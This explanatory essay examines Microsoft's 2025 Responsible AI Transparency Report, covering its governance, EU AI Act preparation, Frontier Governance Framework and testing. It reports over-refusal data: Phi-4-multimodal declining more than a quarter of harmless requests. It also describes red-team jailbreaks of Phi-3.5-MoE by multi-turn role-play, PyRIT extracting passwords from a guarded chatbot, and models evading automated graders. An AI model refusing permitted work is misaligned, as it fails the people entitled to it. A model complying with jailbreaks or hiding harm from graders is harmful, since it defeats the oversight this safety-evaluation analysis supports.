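# Microsoft's 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report

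## What the report is and the programme it describes

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), published on 20 June 2025, is the company's second annual public account of how it governs the artificial intelligence it builds and sells. "Responsible AI" is a common industry name for the work of finding and limiting the harm that AI systems can do. Teresa Hutson, a corporate vice president in the Trusted Technology Group, and Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, signed the foreword. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025), published the same day as the report, summed up the year in six takeaways, including wider testing of images, audio and video and preparation for new laws.

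The report mainly covers 2024, with some events from the first five months of 2025. It has a foreword and five parts, on how Microsoft builds AI, how it decides on releases, how it supports customers, how it learns from research and outside advice, and what it plans next. It has more than a hundred footnotes. The first edition appeared in May 2024 and a third followed in 2026.

### Why Microsoft publishes it

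No law required the report, which has its origins in promises from seven AI companies that the White House announced in July 2023. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from a US privacy group, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The promises were not legally binding, and according to JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI*, they applied to generative models more powerful than any then on the market.

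The White House list did include "transparency reports", but narrower ones. According to a summary by the trade association CDIA, such a report would cover a system's capabilities, its limits and the uses it is or is not fit for. Microsoft endorsed the whole list in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) and added commitments of its own. The detailed version set out fourteen, and the thirteenth was a yearly report on the company's "policies, systems, progress, and performance in managing AI responsibly and safely". In *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts*, the foreword to the 2024 edition, Smith and Crampton say this went beyond what the White House had asked for, and the wording of the two commitments supports them.

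The promise was loose. Microsoft undertook to cover how its governance systems work and develop, to include case studies, and to add cybersecurity information "as appropriate", but it named no figures that it would publish every year, no outside auditor and no fixed format. The same paper was stricter about the industry standards Microsoft wanted to help develop for evaluating AI risks, which were to be clear, definite and open to independent evaluation by third parties. Microsoft therefore chose what went into the 2025 report and could leave topics out without breaking any rule. That doesn't make the contents wrong, but readers can infer very little from an omission.

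The foreword is also aimed at customers. Hutson and Crampton write that trustworthy AI is good for business, citing a survey by the market research firm IDC. More than 75% of respondents who used responsible AI tools for risk management said the tools had helped in areas such as data privacy, customer experience and brand reputation. The survey carries the name of Microsoft, which sells such tools.

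### From principles to a rulebook

The programme starts from six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft drafted them in 2016 and formally adopted them in 2018. On its web page about the principles, Microsoft says transparency means that AI systems should be understandable, and accountability means that people should be accountable for AI systems. Engineers would struggle to test a product against statements this broad.

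The Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rulebook for building AI, is meant to fill the gap. The company introduced a first version internally in autumn 2019, then spent a year on a second, which it made public in June 2022. According to the post announcing that release (Microsoft, 2022), the Standard breaks each principle into goals and each goal into requirements that a team must meet, and it links the requirements to tools that help the team do so.

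Accountability, for example, has five goals, one of which concerns impact assessments. The Standard (Microsoft, 2022) requires every team to write down, early in development, how its system could affect people, organisations and society. Reviewers must approve this assessment before development starts. The team must then revise it at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

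The fairness goal on quality of service involves more measurement. A team identifies the demographic groups at risk of worse service, sets a target minimum performance and a maximum gap between groups, and tests the system. If the system falls short, the team must reconsider the design and tell customers about any gaps that remain.

Under the fairness goal, each team decides how large a gap is tolerable and writes its own "Responsible Release Criteria", since the goal gives no figure. Under two other goals, on human oversight and on making a system's behaviour intelligible, a team that misses its criteria must agree a plan with its reviewers for managing the shortfall until it can close it, but those clauses do not require it to hold the product back.

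Still, the programme has affected products. In 2022 Microsoft retired the features of its Azure Face service that inferred emotional states, gender and age from people's faces, as part of bringing the service into line with the Standard. It dropped the emotion feature partly because scientists do not agree on what "emotions" are. A 2020 academic study had found that speech-to-text error rates across the industry were nearly twice as high for some Black speakers as for white ones. Microsoft later acknowledged that its own tests of such software had not covered enough kinds of speech.

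The public 2022 Standard does not contain all the rules behind the products in the 2025 report. In 2023 Microsoft wrote additional internal requirements for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound), and it revised them in 2024, partly to prepare for the EU's AI Act. In February 2025 it published the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate policy for its most capable models. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a rebuilt Standard, with separate chapters for developing AI and for deploying other companies' AI applications.

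### Four functions, and one product followed through them

Microsoft organises the longest part of the report around the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework is voluntary, but in 2023 Microsoft promised to implement it throughout its business and to attest in customer contracts to its alignment with the framework.

The framework has four functions. Governing means setting policies, roles and processes. Mapping means identifying what could go wrong, and measuring means estimating how often it goes wrong and whether a safeguard helps. Managing covers safeguards, and monitoring and repair after release.

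Copilot Voice illustrates all four. In October 2024, Microsoft relaunched Copilot, its AI chat assistant, with a spoken mode that uses the audio abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The governance step was a Sensitive Uses review, an extra internal check for higher-risk AI, which Microsoft considered necessary because voice brought new risks.

To map those risks, the review team coordinated red teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find how it fails. Testers from inside and outside Microsoft attacked the underlying model and the finished application, with and without additional safeguards.

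The product team then assembled test conversations to measure how the system behaved. Some came from human evaluators talking to Copilot Voice, and others from language models told to act like hostile users. Language models scored the results, and human labellers checked the scores by reading the text or listening to the audio. The tests included whether the system could mimic a person's voice and whether spoken tricks could bypass its safeguards.

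To manage the risks it found, the team gave the model further training and standing instructions, and filtered its inputs and outputs. It also added a check against voice mimicry, which blocks any voice output that differs greatly from the preset voices a user can choose.

The procedure is sensible. Testing the model with safeguards off is particularly useful, since a filter can hide a weakness in the model. But Microsoft gives no results. The case study doesn't include the rate of mimicry before or after the block, the number of successful attacks, or a failure level that would have delayed the launch.

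### Who decides

The board of directors oversees the programme through its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which receives regular progress reports and gives guidance. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the Responsible AI Council, which sits below the board and meets every quarter.

Each part of the business has its own chain of responsibility:

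- Responsible AI corporate vice presidents sit on the Council and answer for their group's compliance.
- Division Leads run the processes day to day and keep those executives informed.
- Lead Responsible AI Champs work with the Division Leads to brief teams, put procedures in place and see that people follow them. The champions scheme dates from 2020.

The Office of Responsible AI coordinates the programme. It writes policy after consulting researchers, engineers and lawyers, defines everyone's roles, and runs the oversight processes. The AI Red Team, a central group independent of the product teams, attacks the highest-risk systems before release.

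In 2024, product teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert guidance, and the reviewers responded with recommendations and requirements. Microsoft does not disclose how often reviewers rejected a case or how many launches a review delayed. It also does not explain who decides when a product team and its reviewers disagree, which is probably what an outsider would most like to know.

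Some cases go to Sensitive Uses review. A system qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any one of three criteria:

- It could have a consequential impact on a person's legal status or life opportunities. Microsoft's example is a system that prioritises access to healthcare.
- It could present a risk of significant physical or psychological injury, as a safety alert system in a factory might.
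- It could restrict, infringe or undermine human rights. Here the example is computer vision in public spaces, which could limit freedom of assembly.

The criteria apply to every type of AI, generative or not. They also cover misuse, so a system may need review even if its team intends it for a harmless purpose. The review often leads to requirements stricter than the Standard's.

The weak point is that product teams screen their own systems. Under the Standard, a team answers the screening questions in its impact assessment and reports any match to the Office of Responsible AI, so a team that misjudges its system may never report it. For generative AI, the general review before release gives experts a second chance to notice, but older kinds of AI may not get that review.

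### Developer, seller and product maker

Microsoft's obligations to the public also depend on its role with a given model. It trains some models itself, including the Phi family of small language models. It sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Azure, and makes products that run on models, such as Copilot. Its 2023 commitments were different for each of these roles.

| Microsoft's position | Testing it promised | Documentation it promised |
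|---|---|---|
| Developer of its own models | For new, "highly capable" models: a safety plan before training, and red teaming by outside experts before release | Capabilities, limits, intended and unsupported uses, and a summary of test results |
| Seller of OpenAI's models | Referral of customers to OpenAI's own red teaming results | OpenAI's system cards, which describe each model |
| Maker of applications | For high-risk systems: red teamers who are independent of the product team | Notice to users that they are dealing with AI, and an account of what the system can and cannot do |

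As a seller of models, Microsoft did more in 2024 than it had promised, because its own AI Red Team tested every flagship model the company added to the Azure OpenAI Service. Its record as a developer is harder to judge. Microsoft promised external testers for "highly capable" models but set no threshold for that term, so outsiders cannot tell whether the promise covered Phi. The red teamers in the report's Phi case study come from Microsoft's own team.

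A seller also has less control over how its model is used, because customers build their own applications on it. With these customers, Microsoft relies largely on documents and contracts. Since 2019 it has published 40 Transparency Notes, each describing the abilities, limits and intended uses of one of its platform services. Its enterprise contracts include a code of conduct that requires customers to provide safeguards such as human oversight and access controls.

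The positions overlap. With Copilot Voice, OpenAI made the model and Microsoft made the product. Hutson and Crampton admit that "pinning down how responsibilities fit together is complex". Microsoft planned to start stating in its documentation which tasks belong to the company, the customer and the end user.

### Rules, tests and counts

The report gives three kinds of evidence: written rules, test results and case studies, and counts of activity. An outsider can check some of it much better than the rest.

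Microsoft's rules are the easiest part of the programme to examine, at least as texts, because anyone can read the 2022 Standard, the Frontier Governance Framework or the customers' code of conduct and judge how strict the wording is. Compliance is harder to examine. Microsoft has published its blank template for impact assessments, but the report includes no completed assessment.

Of the report's tests and case studies, those on Phi are the easiest to check. Microsoft released the Phi models and published technical reports on them, so a researcher can download a model and try to repeat a result. A user can try to make Copilot Voice misbehave, but has no test data or scores to compare the outcome with.

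Microsoft is the only source for most of the report's figures, including the 67 red teaming operations in 2024 and the 99 percent completion rate, as of 22 January 2025, for the employee ethics course that covers responsible AI. Readers could check the count of 40 Transparency Notes, since those are public. Other figures are hard to interpret even if they are accurate. For example, Microsoft reports that 77 percent of its Sensitive Uses cases in 2024 involved generative AI, but not how many cases there were.

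## The written rules: EU AI Act preparation and the Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft wrote new internal rules in 2024 mainly because the EU had passed the AI Act, which legally binds the company, and because Microsoft and fifteen other AI organisations had voluntarily promised to manage the dangers of their most capable models. That promise led to the Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025.

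### The AI Act's timetable

The AI Act sets rules for AI according to the risk it poses. It applies to any company, American ones included, that sells AI in the EU or whose systems produce results used there. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. An amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed some of them in July 2026. The table follows European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

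| Date | Duties that begin |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and a duty to improve AI literacy, meaning people's knowledge of how to use AI and what can go wrong |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, and most of the penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI that generates certain sexual images |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications |
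| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that other EU laws regulate |

Under the original law, every rule would have applied by August 2027. The EU delayed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Microsoft's 2025 report deals mainly with the duties that began in February and August 2025, which the delay did not affect.

### Preparing for the bans

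Microsoft began by checking the products it already had on the market to find any that needed new documentation or technical safeguards. It sent its engineering teams questions designed to reveal whether a system might involve a banned practice. Experts reviewed the answers and followed up with teams when something was unclear. The questions remain in an internal workflow tool, so teams building new systems answer them too.

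The company also added to its list of restricted uses. According to Microsoft's voluntary *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (April 2025), these are uses for which the Office of Responsible AI limits what teams may develop or deploy. Microsoft issued new guidance telling marketing and sales staff not to promote general-purpose tools for banned purposes. It also changed its customer contracts, and its code of conduct for enterprise AI services now expressly prohibits social scoring, the practice of rating people on their behaviour or character.

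These steps cover a product's design, sale and use by customers, and a banned practice could arise at any of those points. But Microsoft doesn't disclose how many systems it surveyed, how many raised a concern, or whether it changed or withdrew any. Like the screening for Sensitive Uses review, the survey relies on teams to judge their own systems.

The bans became enforceable in August 2025, and by early 2026 no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of legal commentaries. The lack of a case against Microsoft is therefore weak evidence that the company complied.

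Microsoft's summary of the bans is looser than its preparations. It gives "social scoring and real-time biometric identification" as examples of what the law forbids. The wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, is narrower on both:

- **Real-time biometric identification** means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces, as events happen. The Act bans it only for law enforcement in publicly accessible places. Even there, police may use it to search for certain victims, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in serious crimes. A shop that scanned its customers' faces would not break this ban, though it might break data protection law.
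- **Social scoring** is illegal only if the score leads to certain kinds of bad treatment. The treatment must be unjustified or disproportionate, or occur in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

The summary is also too narrow in one respect. Microsoft describes the provisions as bans on "the use of AI", but seven of the original eight also forbid companies to put such systems on the market. The market ban matters more to a seller like Microsoft, and its guidance for sales staff suggests that it understood this.

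A ninth ban took effect in December 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. An ordinary image generator can fall under the ban if it produces such material in a foreseeable and repeatable way and its provider lacks adequate safeguards. Microsoft offers several image generators, so it would need to add to the questions it wrote for the 2025 deadline.

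### The literacy duty

Microsoft reports "various initiatives to promote AI literacy" among employees, customers and others. The AI Act duty that applied at the time covered only companies' staff and others who operated AI on their behalf, but it was stricter. It required companies to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that these people had sufficient AI literacy. The completion rate for Microsoft's ethics course doesn't show what employees learned.

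The law has since moved closer to Microsoft's wording. Companies must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. The European Union said it relaxed the duty because the stricter version did not suit every kind of company and was a particular burden on smaller ones.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

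The European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform many different tasks and that developers can build into many products. The duties fall on the model's provider, the organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. By that definition, Microsoft is the provider of Phi, while OpenAI is probably the provider of GPT-4o even when a customer buys access through Azure.

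The Code of Practice is the EU's voluntary guide to meeting these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. Microsoft joined the drafting process in 2024 and began preparing from the drafts. It wrote requirements for each model that set out the evaluations, documents and disclosures a team must complete. It was also connecting its review tool to its model training systems to record training details automatically. These records should be more reliable than descriptions teams write months later, but the work was unfinished when the report appeared.

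The report came out before the final Code, so it doesn't settle whether Microsoft would sign. In July 2025 Brad Smith indicated that the company probably would, while Meta declined to sign, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft signs up for European Union’s AI code of conduct* (2025). Microsoft was among the first 26 signatories, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August, and it appears on the European Commission's list. It later joined a task force, led by the EU's AI Office, on putting the Code into practice, according to MLex's *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*.

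The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that sign the Code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, and that the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they follow it. But the legal protection is limited. European Parliament Research notes that only formal harmonised standards create a presumption that a company complies, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

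Microsoft also promised to publish new information in the second half of 2025 about the content it uses to train its own general-purpose models. TechCentral.ie reported that signatories of the Code must publish summaries of their training data, so the promise probably added little to what Microsoft would have to disclose anyway. The company did not say which models it would cover or how detailed the information would be. A researcher or copyright owner would want to know the main sources behind a particular Phi model, but Microsoft could arguably keep its promise by listing only broad categories.

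### One model's route through the Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft traces its policy for highly capable models to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the sixteen organisations made in May 2024, at the time of an AI summit in Seoul, with the support of governments. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) lists three tracked capabilities, meaning dangerous abilities that the company watches for:

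- significant help to someone trying to develop and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- significant help to someone trying to carry out highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks
- advanced autonomy, the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, including AI research

Suppose Microsoft uses 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a coding model in pre-training, the first main stage of training. The model would need screening for that reason alone, because the threshold is 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with fewer operations would also need screening if its team were aiming for frontier capabilities or if Microsoft expected it to have them.

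Microsoft screens models using benchmarks, or standard tests, for six general skills such as scientific reasoning, tool use and advanced software engineering. It chooses benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70 percent, because an easier test could hardly reveal a jump in ability. It screens a model during pre-training, after pre-training, before release, and then at least every six months. Microsoft treats strong general skills as an early warning of weapons and cyberattack capabilities, which these benchmarks don't test directly. It intends to test more directly as evaluation methods improve.

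Suppose the coding model is far better at software engineering than any existing model. That counts as a frontier capability, which Microsoft defines as a significant jump beyond the frontier in one general skill, or performance beyond the frontier in most general skills. The model therefore gets a deeper assessment.

It would not have met that definition if it had only equalled the best rival. The rule makes sense if a new model's danger comes from what it adds to the models people can already use. But once a competitor has released a dangerous model, the rule, read literally, would let Microsoft build an equally dangerous one without assessing it in depth.

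In the deeper assessment, testers try to bring out the model's full capabilities. They may train it further, connect it to tools or have several copies work together. They should allow for the resources a real attacker would have. They record their methods, results and any doubts about the tests' validity. Outside experts take part "as appropriate". Reviewers also consider how much help an attacker could already get elsewhere, including from models that anyone can download.

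Each tracked capability then gets a rating of low, medium, high or critical. For cyberattacks, "high" means the model gives "meaningful uplift" to people of low to medium skill in carrying out "highly disruptive or destructive cyber-attacks", for example by finding and combining unknown software flaws. For autonomy, a model is rated "high" if it can either complete varied tasks equivalent to "multiple days' worth of generalist human labor" and recover from complex errors, or do "the vast majority of coding tasks at the level of expert humans". Suppose the coding model is rated high for both cyberattacks and autonomy, and low for weapons.

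This model has a rating above medium, so it needs more protection than Microsoft's ordinary release rules require. Microsoft must encrypt its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and restrict access to them. Security should withstand most criminal hacking groups and disloyal insiders. The company can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and release it first to a small group of trusted users. Testers then reassess the model, and every rating must be low or medium before release.

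Refusal training might well lower the cyberattack rating, but the autonomy rating seems harder to lower, because customers would want a coding model for its ability to work for days without help. None of the safety measures Microsoft lists is designed specifically for autonomy.

If the ratings fall, staff send them to the executives responsible for AI governance and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, that the benefits outweigh it and that the release would be secure. The executives or their delegates make the final decision. Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until it can.

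This promise is strong as written because it covers development as well as release, though Microsoft alone decides whether it has reduced a risk enough. The policy provides for internal audit, board oversight and protection for employees who report concerns, but it gives no outside body the power to order a pause.

### Thresholds in words

Most of the rating thresholds are verbal descriptions. Microsoft argues that they are flexible across different models and contexts while experts are still learning how to assess these risks. Its G7 filing supports that argument, because Microsoft writes there that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings and have not kept pace with what AI can do. A numerical limit based on such benchmarks could look exact but measure the wrong thing.

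"Meaningful uplift" has no stated size, so two careful reviewers could rate the same results differently, and an outsider who hasn't seen the results couldn't tell who was right. The autonomy scale is more concrete. A low rating corresponds to software tasks that take a person less than an hour, and a medium rating to tasks of a few hours with human help when complex errors occur. But a model that can work alone for a day still falls somewhere between medium and high.

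Microsoft could keep defining its thresholds in words and still make them easier to check. For example, it could measure how often novices complete a simulated cyberattack with and without a model, and announce beforehand what difference would lead to a "high" rating. Since Microsoft has so much freedom of judgement, it should at least publish the reasoning behind each rating.

### The February 2026 version

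Microsoft published the second version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2026. The company attributes the changes to the finished Code of Practice and to new frontier AI laws in California and New York.

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models Microsoft screens | Those it designs for or expects to have frontier capabilities, and any above 10²⁶ operations | Those that frontier AI laws cover, such as the EU, California and New York laws |
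| Fine-tuned models | No separate rule | Screening if fine-tuning takes more than one-third of the computing used for the base model |
| Tracked capabilities | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change in the model's risk |
| Review of the policy | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
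| Publishing changes | "Where appropriate" | Within 30 days, if the change is material |

Linking the policy to legislation has the advantage that Microsoft cannot change a legal definition by itself. But the company has dropped its commitment to screen any model it expects to have frontier capabilities. If a new technique produced a dangerous model that the laws did not cover, the policy would no longer require Microsoft to screen it. The new version still uses "frontier capabilities" as the condition for a deeper assessment but omits the earlier definition, which leaves more to Microsoft's judgement.

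The rule on fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, matters because Microsoft builds so much on other companies' models. If a base model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, Microsoft would screen its own version after adding more than 10²⁵. If another company hasn't disclosed its figure, Microsoft assumes 10²⁵ for the base model and would screen its version after adding more than about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Reselling an OpenAI model without further training would not trigger screening. Microsoft describes the policy as governing its own development of frontier models, so it gives little assurance about the OpenAI models Microsoft sells.

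Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model after release. Harmful manipulation means distorting people's beliefs or behaviour strategically and at scale. Microsoft's customer rules already forbid manipulative uses, but the company sets no risk levels for either danger and says it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept. Without those levels, it is unclear how the requirement to bring every rating down to low or medium applies to these two dangers.

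Microsoft no longer automatically repeats the deeper assessment every six months, though it still repeats the benchmark screening at least that often. A reasonable argument for the change is that a model that hasn't changed may not need the same tests again. However, a model can become more dangerous without changing, for example when attackers learn better ways to use it. Under the new rule, Microsoft has to notice the increased danger before it repeats the assessment.

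The revision also improves some procedures. Specialists independent of the development team now decide whether to involve outside evaluators, and Microsoft promises to disclose their role where applicable. It has also added screening after post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour.

### The promised risk classifications

In both versions, Microsoft promises to publish information about a model's risk classification, while withholding commercial secrets and details that could help an attacker. The 2025 report contains no such classification. Its account of the policy covers its purpose and origins but doesn't mention any model that has gone through the process.

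Microsoft may have had no ratings to publish. The report mainly covers 2024, before the policy was public, and the Phi models are small, so they may not have needed screening or may have shown no frontier capabilities. But Microsoft doesn't say so, and readers can't rule out that it rated a model and kept the result private. Microsoft could remove the doubt with one sentence about each new model, stating whether it screened the model and what it found. That sentence would fit best in the documentation released with the model, where Microsoft has committed to summarising any deeper assessment.

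## Tests, tools and case studies

Microsoft tests its AI mainly with red teamers, who look for ways to make a system fail, and automated pipelines, which estimate how often it fails. The 2025 report explains both methods well but gives few results. Microsoft's research papers provide some of the missing results.

### Red teaming

Microsoft's AI Red Team ran 67 operations in 2024, including tests of Copilots, every Phi release and every flagship model new to the Azure OpenAI Service. The team also tested several kinds of system for the first time, including ones that alter images, interpret video, or generate video or audio from text. It added more languages, emotional expressions and singing to its test prompts. Product teams also attack their own systems before release, using tools and guidance from the AI Red Team.

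*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red-teaming operation works. The team first asks what harm a system could do, given its abilities and where people will use it, and then works backwards to how someone could cause it. Testers act as hostile users and as ordinary people who run into a failure by accident. They use software to try many prompts quickly, but turn to human experts in fields such as medicine, where AI graders are less reliable.

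In one operation, the team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without stating their gender. It ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the images by hand to look for stereotypes. In another, it found that a video-processing service used an outdated component that could give an attacker access to internal systems. The service's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

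The second case is unusual because Microsoft reports how it ended. The AI Red Team only identifies risks, and product teams have to fix them. For most of the 67 operations, Microsoft doesn't disclose what the testers found, whether the product team fixed it, or whether any finding stopped a release.

It is also unclear what counts as an operation. Bullwinkel and colleagues count more than 80 between 2021 and October 2024, covering over 100 products. Apps and features made up 45% of those products and models 24%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. But *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024), from the same team, reports more than 100 operations. One figure may be for products and the other for operations. Until Microsoft defines the term, readers can learn little from a change in the figure from one year to another.

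In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) accept that red teaming can help make AI safer, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Microsoft's red teamers avoid this mistake. They write that securing AI will never be complete, and they distinguish red teaming from benchmarking. The criticism applies more to anyone who treats the 67 operations as evidence that the products are safe.

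### How the measurement pipeline works

A red teamer can show that a failure is possible, but a company also needs to know how common it is. Microsoft estimates this with a pipeline that works much like the Copilot Voice tests. One AI model plays a hostile user, another grades the system's responses, and people check some of the grades. Human experts write the grader's instructions, and Microsoft adjusts the grader if its grades differ too often from those people give. The pipeline produces a defect rate, which is the share of responses that the grader marked as harmful.

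In 2024 Microsoft extended the pipeline to images, false election information and the copying of protected material such as song lyrics and code. For audio, the pipeline transcribes the speech and grades the text. This works for harmful words, but a transcript doesn't preserve tone or show that a system has imitated someone's voice.

The grader's mistakes affect the final rate. A grader can miss harmful responses and can also flag harmless ones, so:

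measured rate = (true rate × share of harmful responses caught) + (share of harmless responses × share of those wrongly flagged)

Suppose that 2% of a system's responses are harmful, and that the grader flags 90% of them but also 3% of harmless responses. The measured rate is about 4.7%, more than twice the true one. If a new safeguard then cuts the true rate by 75%, to 0.5%, the measured rate falls by only about 28%, to about 3.4%.

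Grading errors can also make a safeguard look better than it is. If training leads a model to phrase harmful answers in ways the grader doesn't recognise, the measured rate of harmful answers will fall even if the model is no safer.

The 2025 report contains no figures for how well the grader agrees with people. *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023) includes some for an early version of the pipeline. People and GPT-4 each scored 266 answers from 1 to 5 on whether the source documents supported them. The scores matched exactly 60% of the time and were within one point 80.5% of the time. The researchers called these results preliminary and hadn't yet measured how often people agreed with each other, so it is hard to judge whether 60% is poor.

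Magooda and colleagues also warn that a defect rate of 0% means only that a system passed the current tests. They recommend using the rates to compare systems or to track a known problem over time. This is sensible because a comparison may still be sound if the grader makes the same mistakes on both systems. But such comparisons require a fixed set of tests, and in 2024 Microsoft trained its simulated attackers to write more effective prompts. A system could score worse after such a change without having become more dangerous.

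### What customers get

Microsoft offers versions of these methods to customers. PyRIT, the AI Red Team's software, has been free for anyone to use and modify since February 2024. It stores test prompts, rewrites them in different forms, sends them to a system and scores the replies. It can also use one AI model to attack another over a long conversation. Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried it on Gandalf, a game in which a chatbot guards a password at each of ten levels. PyRIT extracted the first four passwords.

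In April 2025 Microsoft built PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, its platform for developing AI applications, as an "AI Red Teaming Agent" that attacks a customer's system and writes a report. Foundry also has a version of the measurement pipeline, which can now grade images. It also checks whether AI agents, which carry out tasks using other software, understood the request, chose the right tools and kept to the task.

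While an application is running, Azure AI Content Safety scans what users enter and what the AI produces, and blocks harmful text and images. A model that Microsoft previewed in September 2024 examines images and text together, since a harmless photo and a harmless caption can be hateful when combined. Another feature looks for sentences in the AI's output that the application's source documents don't support, and either deletes them or rewrites them to match. In May 2025 Microsoft added a check on whether agents stick to their task.

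The Transparency Note for Foundry's safety evaluations describes limitations of the grader that the 2025 report leaves out. Microsoft compared the grader with human labellers on 500 English texts and 500 samples involving images. Agreement was high for sexual and self-harm content but lower for violence and hate, partly because the labellers and the grader had different instructions. Microsoft doesn't publish the agreement rates. It warns that the grader may score severe violence as "low", and that the test for hateful content doesn't cover disability, sexuality or religion.

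The report's main example of a customer using these tools is EdChat, a chatbot for schools in South Australia that uses Azure AI Content Safety. About 1,500 students and 150 teachers took part in an eight-week trial. Microsoft reports that the trial increased the education department's confidence in the safety measures. It does not report how many harmful messages the filter caught or missed, or how often it blocked legitimate questions.

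### The Phi models

The case study on the Phi models has the most test results. Microsoft's developers used a "break-fix" cycle. They assembled safety examples, trained the model on them, ran standard tests, and gave the most promising versions to the AI Red Team. They then turned the weaknesses the team found into new training examples and repeated the process.

According to the 2025 report, Phi-3 models produced 75% less harmful content on average after several rounds. The report doesn't give the starting rate, and a fall from 40% to 10% would matter much more than one from 4% to 1%. The figure comes from *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024), which charts the rates before and after for each type of harm. Haider and colleagues note that the percentages are "inflated" because the AI Red Team wrote the prompts to provoke harmful answers. Neither the report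 nor the paper gives the number of prompts.

A bigger problem is that the developers had also trained the models on examples designed to fix weaknesses the AI Red Team had reported. If the team found those weaknesses using the same prompts as the test, the result partly measures how well the models learned to handle familiar attacks. Haider and colleagues don't mention setting any prompts aside for testing. The 75% is therefore good evidence that the developers fixed many of the problems they knew about, but weaker evidence about new ones. The 2025 report also applies the figure to Phi-3 Vision, which accepts images, although the paper covers only the text models.

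The paper also says that the AI Red Team got Phi-3.5-MoE, a later model, to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech by drawing it into role-play over several messages. This worked in all four languages tested. The report leaves this out and mentions only a milder finding from the same tests, that the model sometimes refused requests in English when the user had written in another language.

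Microsoft reports "significant safety gains" for Phi-4 with text and images. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) gives more precise results for text. In the table, a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, and Llama-3.2-3B is a Meta model of similar size.

| | Phi-3.5-mini | Phi-4-mini | Phi-4-multimodal | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses to simulated hostile users | 4% | 3.75% | 4% | 5% |
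| The same, with known jailbreaks added | 7.5% | 1.25% | 2.25% | 8% |
| Harmful requests refused | 87% | 93.5% | 92% | 92.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 21.2% | 20.8% | 26.4% | 15.6% |

The new models improved mainly in resisting known jailbreaks. On prompts without jailbreaks, they did about as well as the old model. Phi-4-multimodal also refused more than a quarter of harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. A model can reduce its harmful output by refusing more often, so the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests both matter, but the report mentions only the higher rate for harmful ones.

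### Guessing personal traits from a voice

Phi-4-multimodal also accepts speech, which raises the risk that it will guess a speaker's religion, health or origins. According to the 2025 report, the model inferred such traits in 27% of test prompts, and a system message (a standing instruction from the developer) cut this to 0.4%.

According to the technical report, Microsoft's researchers tested the model with prompts recorded in various voices. Each prompt contained an unrelated statement, such as "Fire is hot.", and a direct request to infer one of 12 traits. GPT-4 then judged whether the model had done so. Qwen2-Audio, a rival model, inferred the trait in 49% of cases. Since every prompt asked for a guess, the 27% doesn't show how often the model would infer traits without being asked in ordinary conversation.

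The researchers used "hundreds" of prompts but did not give an exact number. If they used 500, a rate of 0.4% would mean two failures, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.05% to 1.4%. But the fall from 27% is still far too large to be due to chance.

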